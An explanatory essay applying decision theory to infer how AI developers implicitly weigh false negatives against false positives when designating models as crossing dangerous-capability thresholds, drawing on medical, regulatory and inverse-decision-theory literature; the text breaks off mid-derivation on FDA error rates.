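# Inferring the cost ratios implied by AI developers' capability thresholds

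## How a decision cutoff encodes a ratio of costs

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish policies that require stronger safeguards for models with dangerous abilities. Tests of a new model rarely settle whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, but the company must still treat the model as either dangerous or ordinary, and either choice could be wrong. According to decision theory, anyone who acts once the probability of danger passes a certain level is treating one mistake as a specific number of times as bad as the other, even if they have never thought about the ratio. An outsider who knew the level could calculate the ratio and ask whether it suits the company alone or society as a whole.

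### Frameworks, thresholds and designations

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, dates the first ones to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The frameworks mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Many of their commitments are voluntary.

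A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in a developer's framework, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is an example. According to the summary in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

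A capability threshold stands in for a risk threshold, which is harder to state. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a risk threshold as a direct limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Developers have mostly avoided setting such limits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that aviation regulators can cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on failures they understand, while AI developers have no comparable record. Most frameworks use capability thresholds instead because capabilities are easier to measure than risks.

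A designation is the developer's decision to treat a particular model as having crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that it believed its model Astra met the Critical cybersecurity threshold, the first of its models to do so. Developers also make precautionary designations when they have not found the capability but cannot rule it out. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put enhanced safeguards on new models because internal testing could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon.

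Frameworks differ in what a designation triggers, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, identifies commitments they share. Developers commit to securing the model's weights (the trained numbers needed to run a copy) against increasingly sophisticated thieves, adding deployment measures that make misuse harder, and halting development or deployment if those measures fall short. For customers, some of this means restricted access or a later release.

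The capability threshold describes an ability. The cutoff, written p*, is how probable it must be that a model has that ability before the developer designates it. A framework can describe the ability in detail without specifying the cutoff.

### The two errors and the rule

The model either has the dangerous capability or lacks it, and the developer either designates it or does not.

| | Model has the capability | Model lacks the capability |
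|---|---|---|
| **Developer designates** | Correct: stronger safeguards meet a real danger | False positive: delay, refused requests and forgone benefits, with no danger to justify them |
| **Developer does not designate** | False negative: a dangerous model runs under ordinary safeguards | Correct: ordinary release |

The harm term is the expected cost of a false negative, and the loss term is the expected cost of a false positive. Each compares the wrong decision with the right one for the same underlying state, so two numbers cover all four outcomes. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) make the same reduction for the medical version of the problem, which they credit to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. They start with four values, for treating or not treating a patient who is or is not ill, and reduce them to two differences: how much the ill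 gain from treatment and how much the healthy lose from it.

Let p be the probability, after all the test results are in, that the model has the capability. Leaving the model undesignated has an expected cost of p times the harm term, since that choice is a mistake only if the capability is there. Designating has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the loss term. Designating is therefore the cheaper choice when

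p × harm term > (1 − p) × loss term.

Now divide both sides by the loss term, and write R for the cost ratio, the harm term divided by the loss term. The condition becomes p × R > 1 − p, or p × (1 + R) > 1. The cutoff is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

p* = 1 / (1 + R).

The same equation solved for R turns a cutoff back into a ratio:

R = (1 − p*) / p*.

Most users of the rule set the costs first and then compute the cutoff. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for kidneys from deceased donors, which can either stay on the standard sequence of offers or be routed elsewhere. It assigns a cost of 1 to wrongly keeping a kidney on the sequence and a cost of β to wrongly diverting one, so keeping it is the better choice once the probability that it belongs there reaches 1/(1 + β). The main results use a β of 0.5, which gives a cutoff of two thirds. R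 can also be below 1, since a decision-maker who minds false positives more than false negatives will want better-than-even odds before acting.

Inference about AI developers requires working backward from the cutoff to the ratio, which is routine in medical statistics. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more and decline it otherwise. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 0.8/0.2 = 4. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* applies the same conversion to heart patients. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses it to show that a 5% cutoff treats a missed malignancy as about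 19 times as bad as a needless referral.

| Cutoff p* | Implied cost ratio R |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

A one-point change in the cutoff affects R much more when the cutoff is low. Lowering it from 50% to 49% raises R from 1 to about 1.04, while lowering it from 2% to 1% roughly doubles R. Frameworks of this kind concern rare and very large harms, so the relevant cutoffs are probably near the bottom of the table, where a small error in estimating the cutoff produces a large error in the ratio.

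The ratio also doesn't determine the absolute costs. A developer that puts the cost of a false positive at $1 billion and of a false negative at $19 billion has a cutoff of 5%, and so does one that puts them at $1 million and $19 million. Using R to calculate the harm therefore requires a separate estimate of the loss term.

### When safeguards cost the same either way

A variant of the two-error rule often fits AI safeguards better. A filter that refuses questions about pathogens inconveniences students and vaccine researchers whether or not the model could have helped a terrorist. It is therefore natural to assign the safeguards a single cost S, include it in both columns of the table, and ask how much harm they prevent.

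Meteorologists have long used this version, which they call the cost-loss model. *GenCast*, a paper on machine-learned weather forecasting, traces it to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. A user can pay C to prepare for bad weather, or not prepare and lose L if it comes. The best strategy is to prepare whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L (*GenCast*, 2023).

That rule assumes preparation removes the whole loss. Safeguards on AI models do not. Bengio and colleagues report tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. That is a success rate for attacks, which differs from the share of harm averted, but it is reason enough not to assume full protection. So let H be the expected harm if the capability is present and the developer does nothing, and let e be the share of H that the safeguards avert. Acting pays when

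p × e × H > S,

which puts the cutoff at S / (e × H).

Suppose the safeguards avert half the harm (e = 0.5) and the developer adopts them when the probability of harm reaches 2%. At that cutoff, 0.02 × 0.5 × H = S, so H/S = 100, and the developer behaves as if the harm were 100 times the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards averted only a tenth of the harm, the same cutoff would imply a ratio of 500, because less effective safeguards are worth adopting at the same probability only if the harm is larger relative to their cost.

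The conversion table gives R = 49 for a 2% cutoff, which looks like a contradiction of the 100 just derived. The two figures measure different things. In the two-error rule the harm term is the net cost of failing to designate a dangerous model, and a developer that fails to designate at least saves the cost of the safeguards. The harm term is therefore e × H − S, and the loss term is S. Dividing one by the other,

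R = (e × H / S) − 1,

which in the example is 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49. Counted this way the two forms agree exactly, at every cutoff. They come apart when someone takes the whole harm H as the harm term, forgetting that safeguards leak and that they cost money even when they work. If protection is complete and the cutoff is low, the slip hardly matters (H/S is 100 at a 1% cutoff, against an R of 99). With leaky safeguards it can matter a good deal.

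A medical example shows why it matters which event p refers to. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a cutoff of the same form, the harm of treatment divided by the product of its efficacy and the severity of the disease, and apply it to a blood thinner for patients who have already had one clot. In the trial they use, 7.1% of untreated patients had another clot, the drug cut that risk by 81.2%, and it was associated with a 4.8% risk of major bleeding. By this formula, doctors should withhold the drug unless the probability of disease exceeds 83%, which no guideline recommends. They argue that the formula double counts recurrence, using it both as the disease whose probability is in question and as the measure of that disease's severity. When they take the diagnosis as certain and ask instead how high the risk of recurrence must be to justify treatment, the cutoff drops to 5.9%.

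Readers can make the same mistake with AI models. Here p is the probability that the model has the capability, and H should include the chance that anyone uses it to do damage. If a capable model would carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500 billion catastrophe, that possibility adds $0.5 billion to H. A reader who takes p to be the probability of the catastrophe and multiplies it by $0.5 billion discounts the harm twice.

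The cost-loss form also shows that a cutoff applies to a particular action rather than to a company as a whole. A minor precaution can be worth taking at a probability too low to justify a more burdensome one. In August 2026, OpenAI could say only that it was unable to rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had not classified the model, but Help Net Security reported that it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that those workloads were still on hold on 18 August. The designation came on 1 September. The same view of the harm could explain both steps if the pause had a lower cutoff than the designation, so anyone inferring a ratio has to say which step it belongs to.

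### Why anyone would infer the ratio

Developers publish their criteria but not a cost ratio. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI at 16% for setting a risk tolerance. It gave partial credit for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but found no explicit link between that definition and the capability thresholds. Anthropic had not explained how it set its thresholds either, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which quotes the company as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Bengio and colleagues observe that risk thresholds are "often implicit" in the responses developers choose, such as restricting access or delaying release, which suggests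 that the thresholds might be inferred from those responses.

The missing number is partly a value judgement, so evidence alone cannot supply it. In the blood-thinner example, some patients consider a clot and a major bleed equally bad, while others consider the clot 22 times worse. With the trial data held fixed, Djulbegovic and colleagues find that this difference alone lowers the cutoff from 5.9% to 0.3%. Similarly, two AI developers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to designate. The Frontier Model Forum expects explicit risk thresholds to require difficult discussions about such trade-offs, and recommends involving stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle. Developers now settle the trade-off in private each time they decide whether to designate. An inferred ratio would let outsiders compare these trade-offs across companies and types of risk, and would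 give them something specific to dispute.

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have inferred the cost ratio for a named AI developer, though the literature is young and scattered enough that one could exist unnoticed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) works in the opposite direction, deriving common thresholds for misuse from expected harm. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk, but for biological risk it still lacks expert estimates of how much a model would help at each stage of an attack. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, infers developers' confidence from their frameworks, rather than their cost ratios. It asks how likely developers are to miss a dangerous capability, and says they should halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits.

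*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) is the nearest match, and it contains the two-error rule for releasing an AI model. Kaur's loss ratio L, the cost of deploying an unsafe model relative to that of an unnecessary delay, is the same as R. Kaur assumes a value for L and calculates how much testing it requires. Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and initially considers the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. To approve the release, the regulator needs a test result at least 100 times more likely from an acceptable model than from an unsafe one. If an unsafe model would misbehave on one prompt in 100, and an acceptable one half as often, 915 prompts without a harmful answer are enough. If both rates are 100 times lower, the regulator needs 92,097 such prompts.

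A developer's cost ratio, L, cannot be inferred from its decision alone, because the strength of evidence that Kaur's rule requires depends on L multiplied by the prior odds of danger. A developer that designates a model on weak evidence may consider a false negative much worse than a false positive, or may have already expected the model to have the capability.

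## What observed decisions can and cannot reveal

### Bounds from single decisions

A single decision gives only a bound on a developer's cost ratio, R, even if an outsider knows how probable the developer thought a dangerous capability was when it decided. Outsiders usually don't know that. A developer that designates a model at p = 10% must have a cutoff of 10% or less, so its R is at least 9. It would have made the same decision with a cutoff of 8% or 0.1%.

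A decision not to designate a model puts an upper bound on R. If the developer leaves a second model undesignated at p = 2%, its cutoff must be at least 2%, so R is at most 49. If the costs were the same for both decisions, R lies between 9 and 49.

A third decision narrows the range only if its probability falls between 2% and 10%. Designating at 40% adds no information, because a developer that designates at 10% will also designate at 40%. At 4%, a designation would put R between 24 and 49, and a decision not to designate would put it between 9 and 24. Some pairs of decisions fit no single cutoff, such as designating at 2% and declining at 10%. Then either the costs differed between the two decisions, the developer does not follow the rule, or the outsider has the probabilities wrong.

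### Why unseen beliefs block the inference

Outsiders are more likely to see test results than the developer's probability. Getting from one to the other takes two further quantities. The prior is the probability the developer gave to the capability before it saw the results. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the results are if the model has the capability than if it lacks it. Bayes' rule combines them most simply as odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

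p / (1 − p) = likelihood ratio × prior / (1 − prior).

Under the two-error rule, the developer designates when the odds on the left exceed 1/R. Rearranging gives the evidence cutoff, the likelihood ratio at which the developer designates:

evidence cutoff = (1 − prior) / (prior × R).

A developer with a prior of 0.5% that considers a false negative 99 times as bad as a false positive has an evidence cutoff of 0.995 / (0.005 × 99), or about 2. A developer with a prior of 5% that considers a false negative only 9 times as bad has a cutoff of 0.95 / (0.05 × 9), which is also about 2. Both designate a model once its results are roughly twice as probable from a capable model as from an incapable one.

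| Prior | Cost ratio R | Cutoff p* | Evidence cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99 | 1% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 49 | 2% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 9 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 2 | 33% | 2.0 |

An outsider who saw only test results and decisions could hardly tell these four developers apart, although the first has a cost ratio about 50 times that of the last. As in Kaur's rule, the decisions depend only on the product of the prior odds and R, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every decision unchanged. Even a thousand decisions about models with the same prior could determine the product precisely without reducing the uncertainty about R. The outsider and the developer may also disagree about how strongly a given result indicates danger, which adds another unknown.

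A rough estimate of the prior gives a rough estimate of R. If the evidence cutoff is 2 and the prior is between 1% and 10%, R is between 4.5 and 49.5.

Economists have the same difficulty with ordinary choices. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) points out that observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. Researchers commonly deal with this by assuming particular expectations, but he thinks it would be better to measure people's subjective probabilities. An AI developer could similarly record its probability before and after testing. The probability after testing would be enough to calculate the bounds described above, and comparing it with the earlier one would show how much weight the developer gave to the tests.

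### What "cannot rule out" implies

Ordinary weighing of costs can lead a developer to make a precautionary designation, so the designation alone does not show extreme caution. With a prior of 5% and an R of 99, the developer designates a model when the likelihood ratio exceeds 0.95 / (0.05 × 99), or about 0.19. A ratio below 1 is evidence of safety, because the results are then more probable from a model that lacks the capability than from one that has it. This developer designates despite such evidence unless the results are more than five times as probable from a model that lacks the capability.

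Suppose a developer has a cost ratio R of 99, which puts its cutoff at 1%, and starts with a 5% probability that a model has the capability. It would designate the model even without testing. Suppose also that a model without the capability would score badly on a test 90% of the time, while a model with it would score badly 30% of the time, perhaps because the testers fail to draw out its full ability. A bad score then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.9, or one third, and lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.7%. This is still above 1%, so the developer designates the model and says that it cannot rule the capability out. A bad score on a second, independent test of the same quality would lower the probability to about 0.6%, and the developer could release the model under ordinary safeguards.

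The evidence cutoff falls below 1 whenever the prior is higher than p*, so a high prior can produce a precautionary designation even when R is low. A developer that designates after the single bad score in the example must have an R of at least 57 if its prior was 5%, but only at least 3 if its prior was 50%. A company whose previous model came close to a capability threshold might well expect the next one to cross it, and could make precautionary designations while regarding the two errors as fairly similar in cost.

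### Inverse decision theory

An outsider who knew the developer's probabilities would still need to know how many decisions it takes to find the cutoff. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, answer this for a general decision-maker. They study inverse decision theory, in which an analyst watches someone make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and infers how that person weighs the two possible errors. Their running example is an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. They describe the doctor's preferences with a single number c, which is the cost of a false positive when the costs of the two errors are scaled to add up to 1, and is the same number as p*.

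Their assumptions are strict. The doctor's costs depend only on the decision and the truth, and a correct decision always costs less than a wrong one. Patients arrive independently from a fixed population. The doctor and the analyst both know that population's statistics, so the analyst can calculate each patient's probability of a heart attack exactly as the doctor would. This assumption removes the problem of unseen beliefs. In the basic version, the doctor also minimises expected cost without error.

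Such a doctor treats exactly those patients whose probability of a heart attack is at least c. The analyst can put the patients in order of probability and look for the point where the decisions switch from no to yes. Each decision gives a bound of the kind described above, and c lies between the highest probability the doctor left untreated and the lowest one the doctor treated. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate will be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions m satisfies

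m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (d × ε),

where d measures how densely the cases cluster around the cutoff.

If cases are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, d is 1, and 369 decisions are enough for a 95% chance of finding the cutoff to within one percentage point. The paper's lower bound implies that no method can guarantee that result with fewer than about 29. For a cutoff of 2%, an error of one point either way leaves R anywhere between 32 and 99. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point would narrow R to between about 47 and 52, but the formula then requires almost 3,700 decisions. Fewer are needed when cases are clustered. If they all fell evenly between 0 and 10%, d would be 10, and one-point precision would take only 37 decisions, which is still a lot for a developer that releases a few major models a year.

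Their least expected result, which follows from the role of d, is that uncertain decisions are more informative than clear ones. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, however they weigh liberty against public health. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, people who weigh the two differently will disagree. When every case is certain, p is always 0 or 1, and every cutoff in between leads to the same decisions, so no number of observations can identify c. By the same reasoning, a developer reveals most about its cost ratio when it decides about models its evaluators disagree on. It reveals nothing when it releases a model that cannot do undergraduate biology, or when it restricts one that testers have watched complete a whole attack.

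Those are also the cases where an outsider's probability is most likely to differ from the developer's. Laidlaw and Russell concede that analysts rarely know the underlying statistics, and they point to standard methods for estimating them from samples. That could work in a hospital, where doctors usually find out later which patients had heart attacks. But if nobody tries to build a weapon with a model the developer left undesignated, the developer may never find out whether the model could have helped.

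Real decision-makers also make mistakes, and how much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate but make the best possible use of them. An analyst who knows this can recover c from as many decisions as before, by using the probability of a heart attack given those two measurements alone. An analyst who does not know which information the doctor ignored can still recover c, but only under an extra technical condition and with more decisions. The number needed to guarantee a precision of ε then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many decisions. An analyst would face the same problem with a developer that relied on automated tests and ignored its expert testers' reports.

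An analyst who knows only that the doctor's rule is close to optimal cannot infer the doctor's cutoff from their decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove this with two doctors who have different cutoffs, one below 50% and one above, but follow an identical rule. The rule is optimal for one doctor and nearly optimal for the other, because few patients fall between the two cutoffs and mistakes about them add little to the average cost. The analyst cannot tell which doctor is which, however many decisions they observe. This is a serious problem for inferences about AI developers, since a company that seldom meets a borderline model loses little from a badly chosen cutoff. The theory also assumes that people minimise expected cost, and Laidlaw and Russell leave other accounts of choice under risk, such as prospect theory, to future work.

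### When the decider can keep testing

Developers can also run another test before deciding. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what an analyst can infer about a decision-maker who has this option. Their main example is sequential hypothesis testing, in which the decision-maker receives evidence one piece at a time, incurs a loss for each piece, and eventually stops and declares which of two hypotheses is true. The best rule sets two thresholds on the probability of the first hypothesis. The decision-maker declares the first hypothesis true above the upper threshold, declares the second true below the lower one, and keeps testing in between.

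Their analyst has different information from Laidlaw and Russell's. The analyst never sees the evidence and does not know how accurate the tests are, but knows the prior, the truth in each case, how often the decider made each declaration and how long testing took on average. The analyst must also observe the decider in at least two environments that differ in the costs of errors but have the same prior, tests and cost of testing.

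Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains that decisions observed in only one environment trivially pass the check for optimal behaviour, whatever the cost of gathering information. Similarly, almost any tastes could explain the purchases of a shopper seen at only one set of prices. With a second environment, the analyst can check whether the decision-maker would have done better by swapping strategies between the two.

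An invented example shows how swapping strategies between environments puts bounds on the harm term. Suppose that half of all models have a dangerous capability. In environment A, a developer tests for five weeks on average, misses 10% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. In environment B, it tests for nine weeks on average, misses 2% of the dangerous models and still wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Using B's strategy in A would catch another 8% of the dangerous models, or 4% of all models, but would take four more weeks. If the developer is right not to do so, then 0.04 times the harm term is at most four weeks, so the harm term in A is at most 100 weeks of testing. The same calculation for using A's strategy in B shows that the harm term in B is at least 100 weeks.

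The error rates give a separate upper bound on R. In A, 10% of the models the developer declares safe are dangerous, so declaring them safe is the right choice, on average, only if R is 9 or less. In B the proportion is about 2.2%, which allows an R of up to 45.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy turn these two kinds of comparison into sets of inequalities. If no costs satisfy all the inequalities, the decider was not behaving optimally and there is no cost ratio to recover. This check would be useful for AI developers because the simpler calculations in this field assume that a ratio exists. If some costs satisfy the inequalities, the analyst gets the full set of those costs, with no grounds for preferring one to another.

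The authors tested the method on simulated deciders. With three environments and 100,000 trials, the recovered set contained the true costs, along with many others that fit the data equally well. In a larger simulation, with four hypotheses, 100 environments and ten million trials, they used an extra criterion to pick a single estimate, which was off by about 4%. That was the lowest error they found as they varied a setting in the criterion, and an analyst would need to know the true costs already to choose the setting that way. Krishnamurthy adds that when both the error costs and the cost of information are unknown, arbitrary choices of the two can pass the test. Even a decider who is indifferent to every outcome passes, unless the analyst requires the inequalities to hold by some margin.

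Applying the method to AI developers would require knowing which models had the capability and comparing decisions across suitable environments. Comparing decisions about biological and cyber capabilities would not work, because the tests and priors differ as well as the costs. It would be better to compare decisions about one capability under two kinds of use, such as a small internal trial and a public release, where the evidence is the same and only the consequences of an error change.

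### Other obstacles and the data that would remove them

Even a precisely known cutoff gives only a ratio, so a developer with cheap safeguards can look as if it greatly fears harm. For example, two developers might both put the harm term at $1 billion. One would have to delay a launch to add safeguards, at a cost of $100 million, so its R is 10 and its cutoff is about 9%. The other has suitable filters ready and would lose only $10 million, so its R is 100 and its cutoff is about 1%. The second developer will designate much more readily, though both put the same value on the harm. Determining whether a high R reflects a large harm term or a small loss term requires an independent estimate of the loss in money, including engineering work, revenue lost during a delay and the value of legitimate requests refused. The sequential method is a partial substitute because it measures errors in weeks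 of testing, which are easier to price than a catastrophe.

Each action has its own cutoff, so a framework with several tiers has several cutoffs. Suppose that a lower tier requires a content filter and has a cutoff of 1%, while an upper tier stops the release and has a cutoff of 9%. The developer designates one model at the lower tier at p = 2% and declines to designate another at the upper tier at p = 5%. An outsider who assumed a single cutoff would conclude that R is at least 49 and also at most 19. Both decisions were consistent with the developer's costs, and the bounds contradict each other only because the outsider treated decisions about two different actions as if they shared a cutoff.

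To avoid this, the outsider must know which tier each decision concerned and which safeguards followed, and then estimate each cutoff separately. Laidlaw and Russell propose the same procedure to test for fairness, for instance whether a doctor applies different cutoffs to insured and uninsured patients. Splitting the decisions this way leaves fewer for each estimate, which matters most when there were few to begin with.

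A developer may also designate a model temporarily to allow time for testing. Suppose that a lasting false positive would cost $100 million and a false negative $1 billion, so R is 10, and that the developer puts the probability of the capability at 3%. The expected cost is $30 million if the developer leaves the model undesignated and $97 million if it designates the model permanently. But the developer could designate the model for one month while running a test that will show whether it has the capability. If it doesn't, the developer lifts the designation after incurring a cost of $10 million, so the expected cost is only $9.7 million. An outsider who took this for a permanent designation would conclude that R is at least 32, more than three times the true figure.

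*Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) models decisions that depend on timing. The decider chooses which test to run next, when to stop and what to declare, and may run out of time at any step. The method infers from the decider's behaviour how much weight it gives to accuracy, to missing the deadline and to the cost of tests. Separating these weights matters because a doctor who stops testing early may care little about errors, or may fear that the patient will deteriorate. Similarly, a developer that stops early may care little about errors, or may fear that a competitor is about to launch. The method takes as given the prior, the power of each test and the risk of running out of time. To apply it to an AI model, an outsider would therefore need dated test results, a list of the tests still pending when the developer designated the model, and a record of whether the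 developer later lifted the designation.

Finally, the mathematical results above assume that the analyst sees a fair sample of decisions, but developers choose which decisions to publish. Suppose a developer with a cutoff of 5% assesses four models, at probabilities of 2%, 4%, 6% and 12%, and designates the last two. If it publishes all four decisions, R must lie between about 16 and 24, which is a good estimate of the true value of 19. If it announces only the designations, the analyst learns only that R is at least about 16. If it announces only the clearest case, the model at 12%, the lower bound drops to about 7.

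The remedy is a log of every model assessed, including those the developer left undesignated or never released, with the probability entered before the decision. If parts of the log were too sensitive to publish, an independent auditor could hold it. A developer could still change its decisions because outsiders were studying them. Krishnamurthy discusses how a radar can hide its objectives from an adversary trying to infer them, and a company that expected to be judged on its cost ratio would have a similar motive. But to appear more worried about false negatives in a complete log, the company would have to designate models at lower probabilities and accept the burdens of doing so.

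## Cost ratios inferred for regulators, doctors and weather forecasters

Economists have inferred the values behind official decisions since the 1970s, mostly for organisations with much fuller records than AI developers publish. McFadden (1975), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, developed a way to infer from an organisation's choices a rule it behaves as if it were following. In a sequel with the same title (1976), he applied the method to the California Division of Highways' choice of freeway routes. He tested what form of cost-benefit calculation the division used, how it valued indirect costs and benefits, and whether political factors influenced it.

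### What a cancer case was worth to the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides which pesticides farmers may use on which crops, and the law requires it to weigh the risks against the economic benefits. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) covers 242 of these decisions, from reviews between 1975 and 1989. Each decision concerned one pesticide on one crop, and all the pesticides had caused cancer in laboratory animals. The EPA banned about 40% of the uses. For many of these uses, it had also published estimates of the cancer risk to consumers and to the workers who sprayed or mixed the pesticide, and of the money growers would lose in the first year of a ban.

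The model assumes that the EPA bans a use when

a × cancer risk + other factors > b × growers' loss.

Researchers can't observe some of the other factors, so they treat them as random. Cropper and colleagues looked for the values of a and b that made the EPA's decisions most probable. The ratio a/b is the amount of growers' money the agency would give up to remove one unit of risk.

In the fullest version of the model, one extra lifetime cancer per million sprayers carried the same weight as about $10,000 a year in growers' losses. The price per case was calculated by assuming that 10,000 people sprayed each pesticide on each crop for 35 years. A one-in-a-million lifetime risk would then cause about 0.00029 cases a year, and $10,000 divided by 0.00029 is roughly $35 million per case, in 1986 dollars. For consumers, the same lifetime risk carried the same weight as about $182,000 a year in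 growers' losses. Spread over 210 million Americans and 70 years, that risk would cause three cases a year, so the implied price was about $60,000 per case.

The EPA was apparently willing to impose nearly 600 times as much cost to prevent a sprayer's cancer as a consumer's. Cropper and colleagues suggest that officials cared more about sprayers because each one faced a larger risk and was easier to identify. They also suggest that officials may have discounted the consumer estimates, which assumed that food carried the maximum legal residue and that farmers sprayed every acre of the crop. In that case, the EPA may have valued the two groups' lives equally. The decisions fit both explanations, so the problem of unseen beliefs remains even though the agency had published its risk estimates.

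The $35 million figure is also uncertain. It assumes 10,000 sprayers, but the paper puts the number for a given crop at between a few dozen and a few thousand. With 1,000 sprayers, the same coefficients imply $355 million per case. Even if 10,000 is right, the standard error was $19.5 million, so the data are compatible with anything from almost nothing to more than $70 million. Data on the risk to sprayers were missing for almost half the uses. The study is much better evidence that the EPA balanced costs against risks than of the exact price it put on a case of cancer.

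A rival theory to that first conclusion holds that regulators use "bright lines", always acting above one level of risk and never acting below another, whatever the cost. The EPA's decisions didn't fit this well. It banned a fungicide called captan on 44 fruits and vegetables, in some cases at extremely low estimated risks, apparently because growers would lose almost nothing. A statistical test gave no reason to prefer the bright-line model to simple balancing. An outsider studying AI developers would need a similar check, because if a company designates every model above a certain test score regardless of cost, its decisions can't reveal a cost ratio.

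Comments from environmental groups also made a ban more likely, and comments from growers made it less likely. Adding these comments to the model hardly changed the implied price of one cancer case among sprayers, which stayed between $32 million and $39 million.

An agency's decisions can imply very different values under different laws. Van Houtven and Cropper's *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* compared EPA decisions under three statutes. According to the Resources article of the same title, the data covered 39 asbestos regulations, 245 pesticide regulations and 40 regulations on air pollutants such as benzene. Costs and benefits helped to explain the decisions under all three laws, including one that prohibited the agency from balancing them, but the implied value of avoiding a cancer case varied widely. A court ruling in 1987 then curtailed some of the balancing. Pooling all these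 decisions would have produced an average that described none of the laws. Similarly, pooling an AI developer's decisions from before and after it rewrote its framework could produce an average that describes neither version.

### Working back from the drug regulator's error rate

Before approving a new drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually requires a trial that a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing, a limit it sets in advance. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked what error rate would minimise the total harm to patients, and then what someone would have to believe about the harms for 2.5% to be the right choice.

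For the first calculation, they needed to know how much harm each error does. They measured the severity of a disease by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07, which served as the harm per patient of approving a useless drug, whatever the disease. By these scores, rejecting an effective drug for pancreatic cancer is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. The calculation also includes the harm to volunteers who take a useless drug during the trial, and the harm to all patients when a larger trial delays an effective one.

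The best error rate was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, more than ten times the usual 2.5%, and 1.2% for prostate cancer. It was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases examined. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. These rates are recommendations derived from stated costs, and they don't show what the FDA itself believes about the two errors.

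The second calculation runs in the opposite direction. Let α be the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that an effective one fails. Write z(α) for the number of standard deviations above average that a normally distributed score exceeds with probability α, so that z(2.5%) is 1.96. If the regulator chose the pass mark to minimise expected harm, a drug that only just passes must be a toss-up between approval and rejection. In the terms used for AI models, approving a useless drug with side effects corresponds to leaving a dangerous model undesignated. The condition for a toss-up is then

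R × (prior odds that the drug is useless) = exp( (z(α)² − z(β)²) / 2 ).

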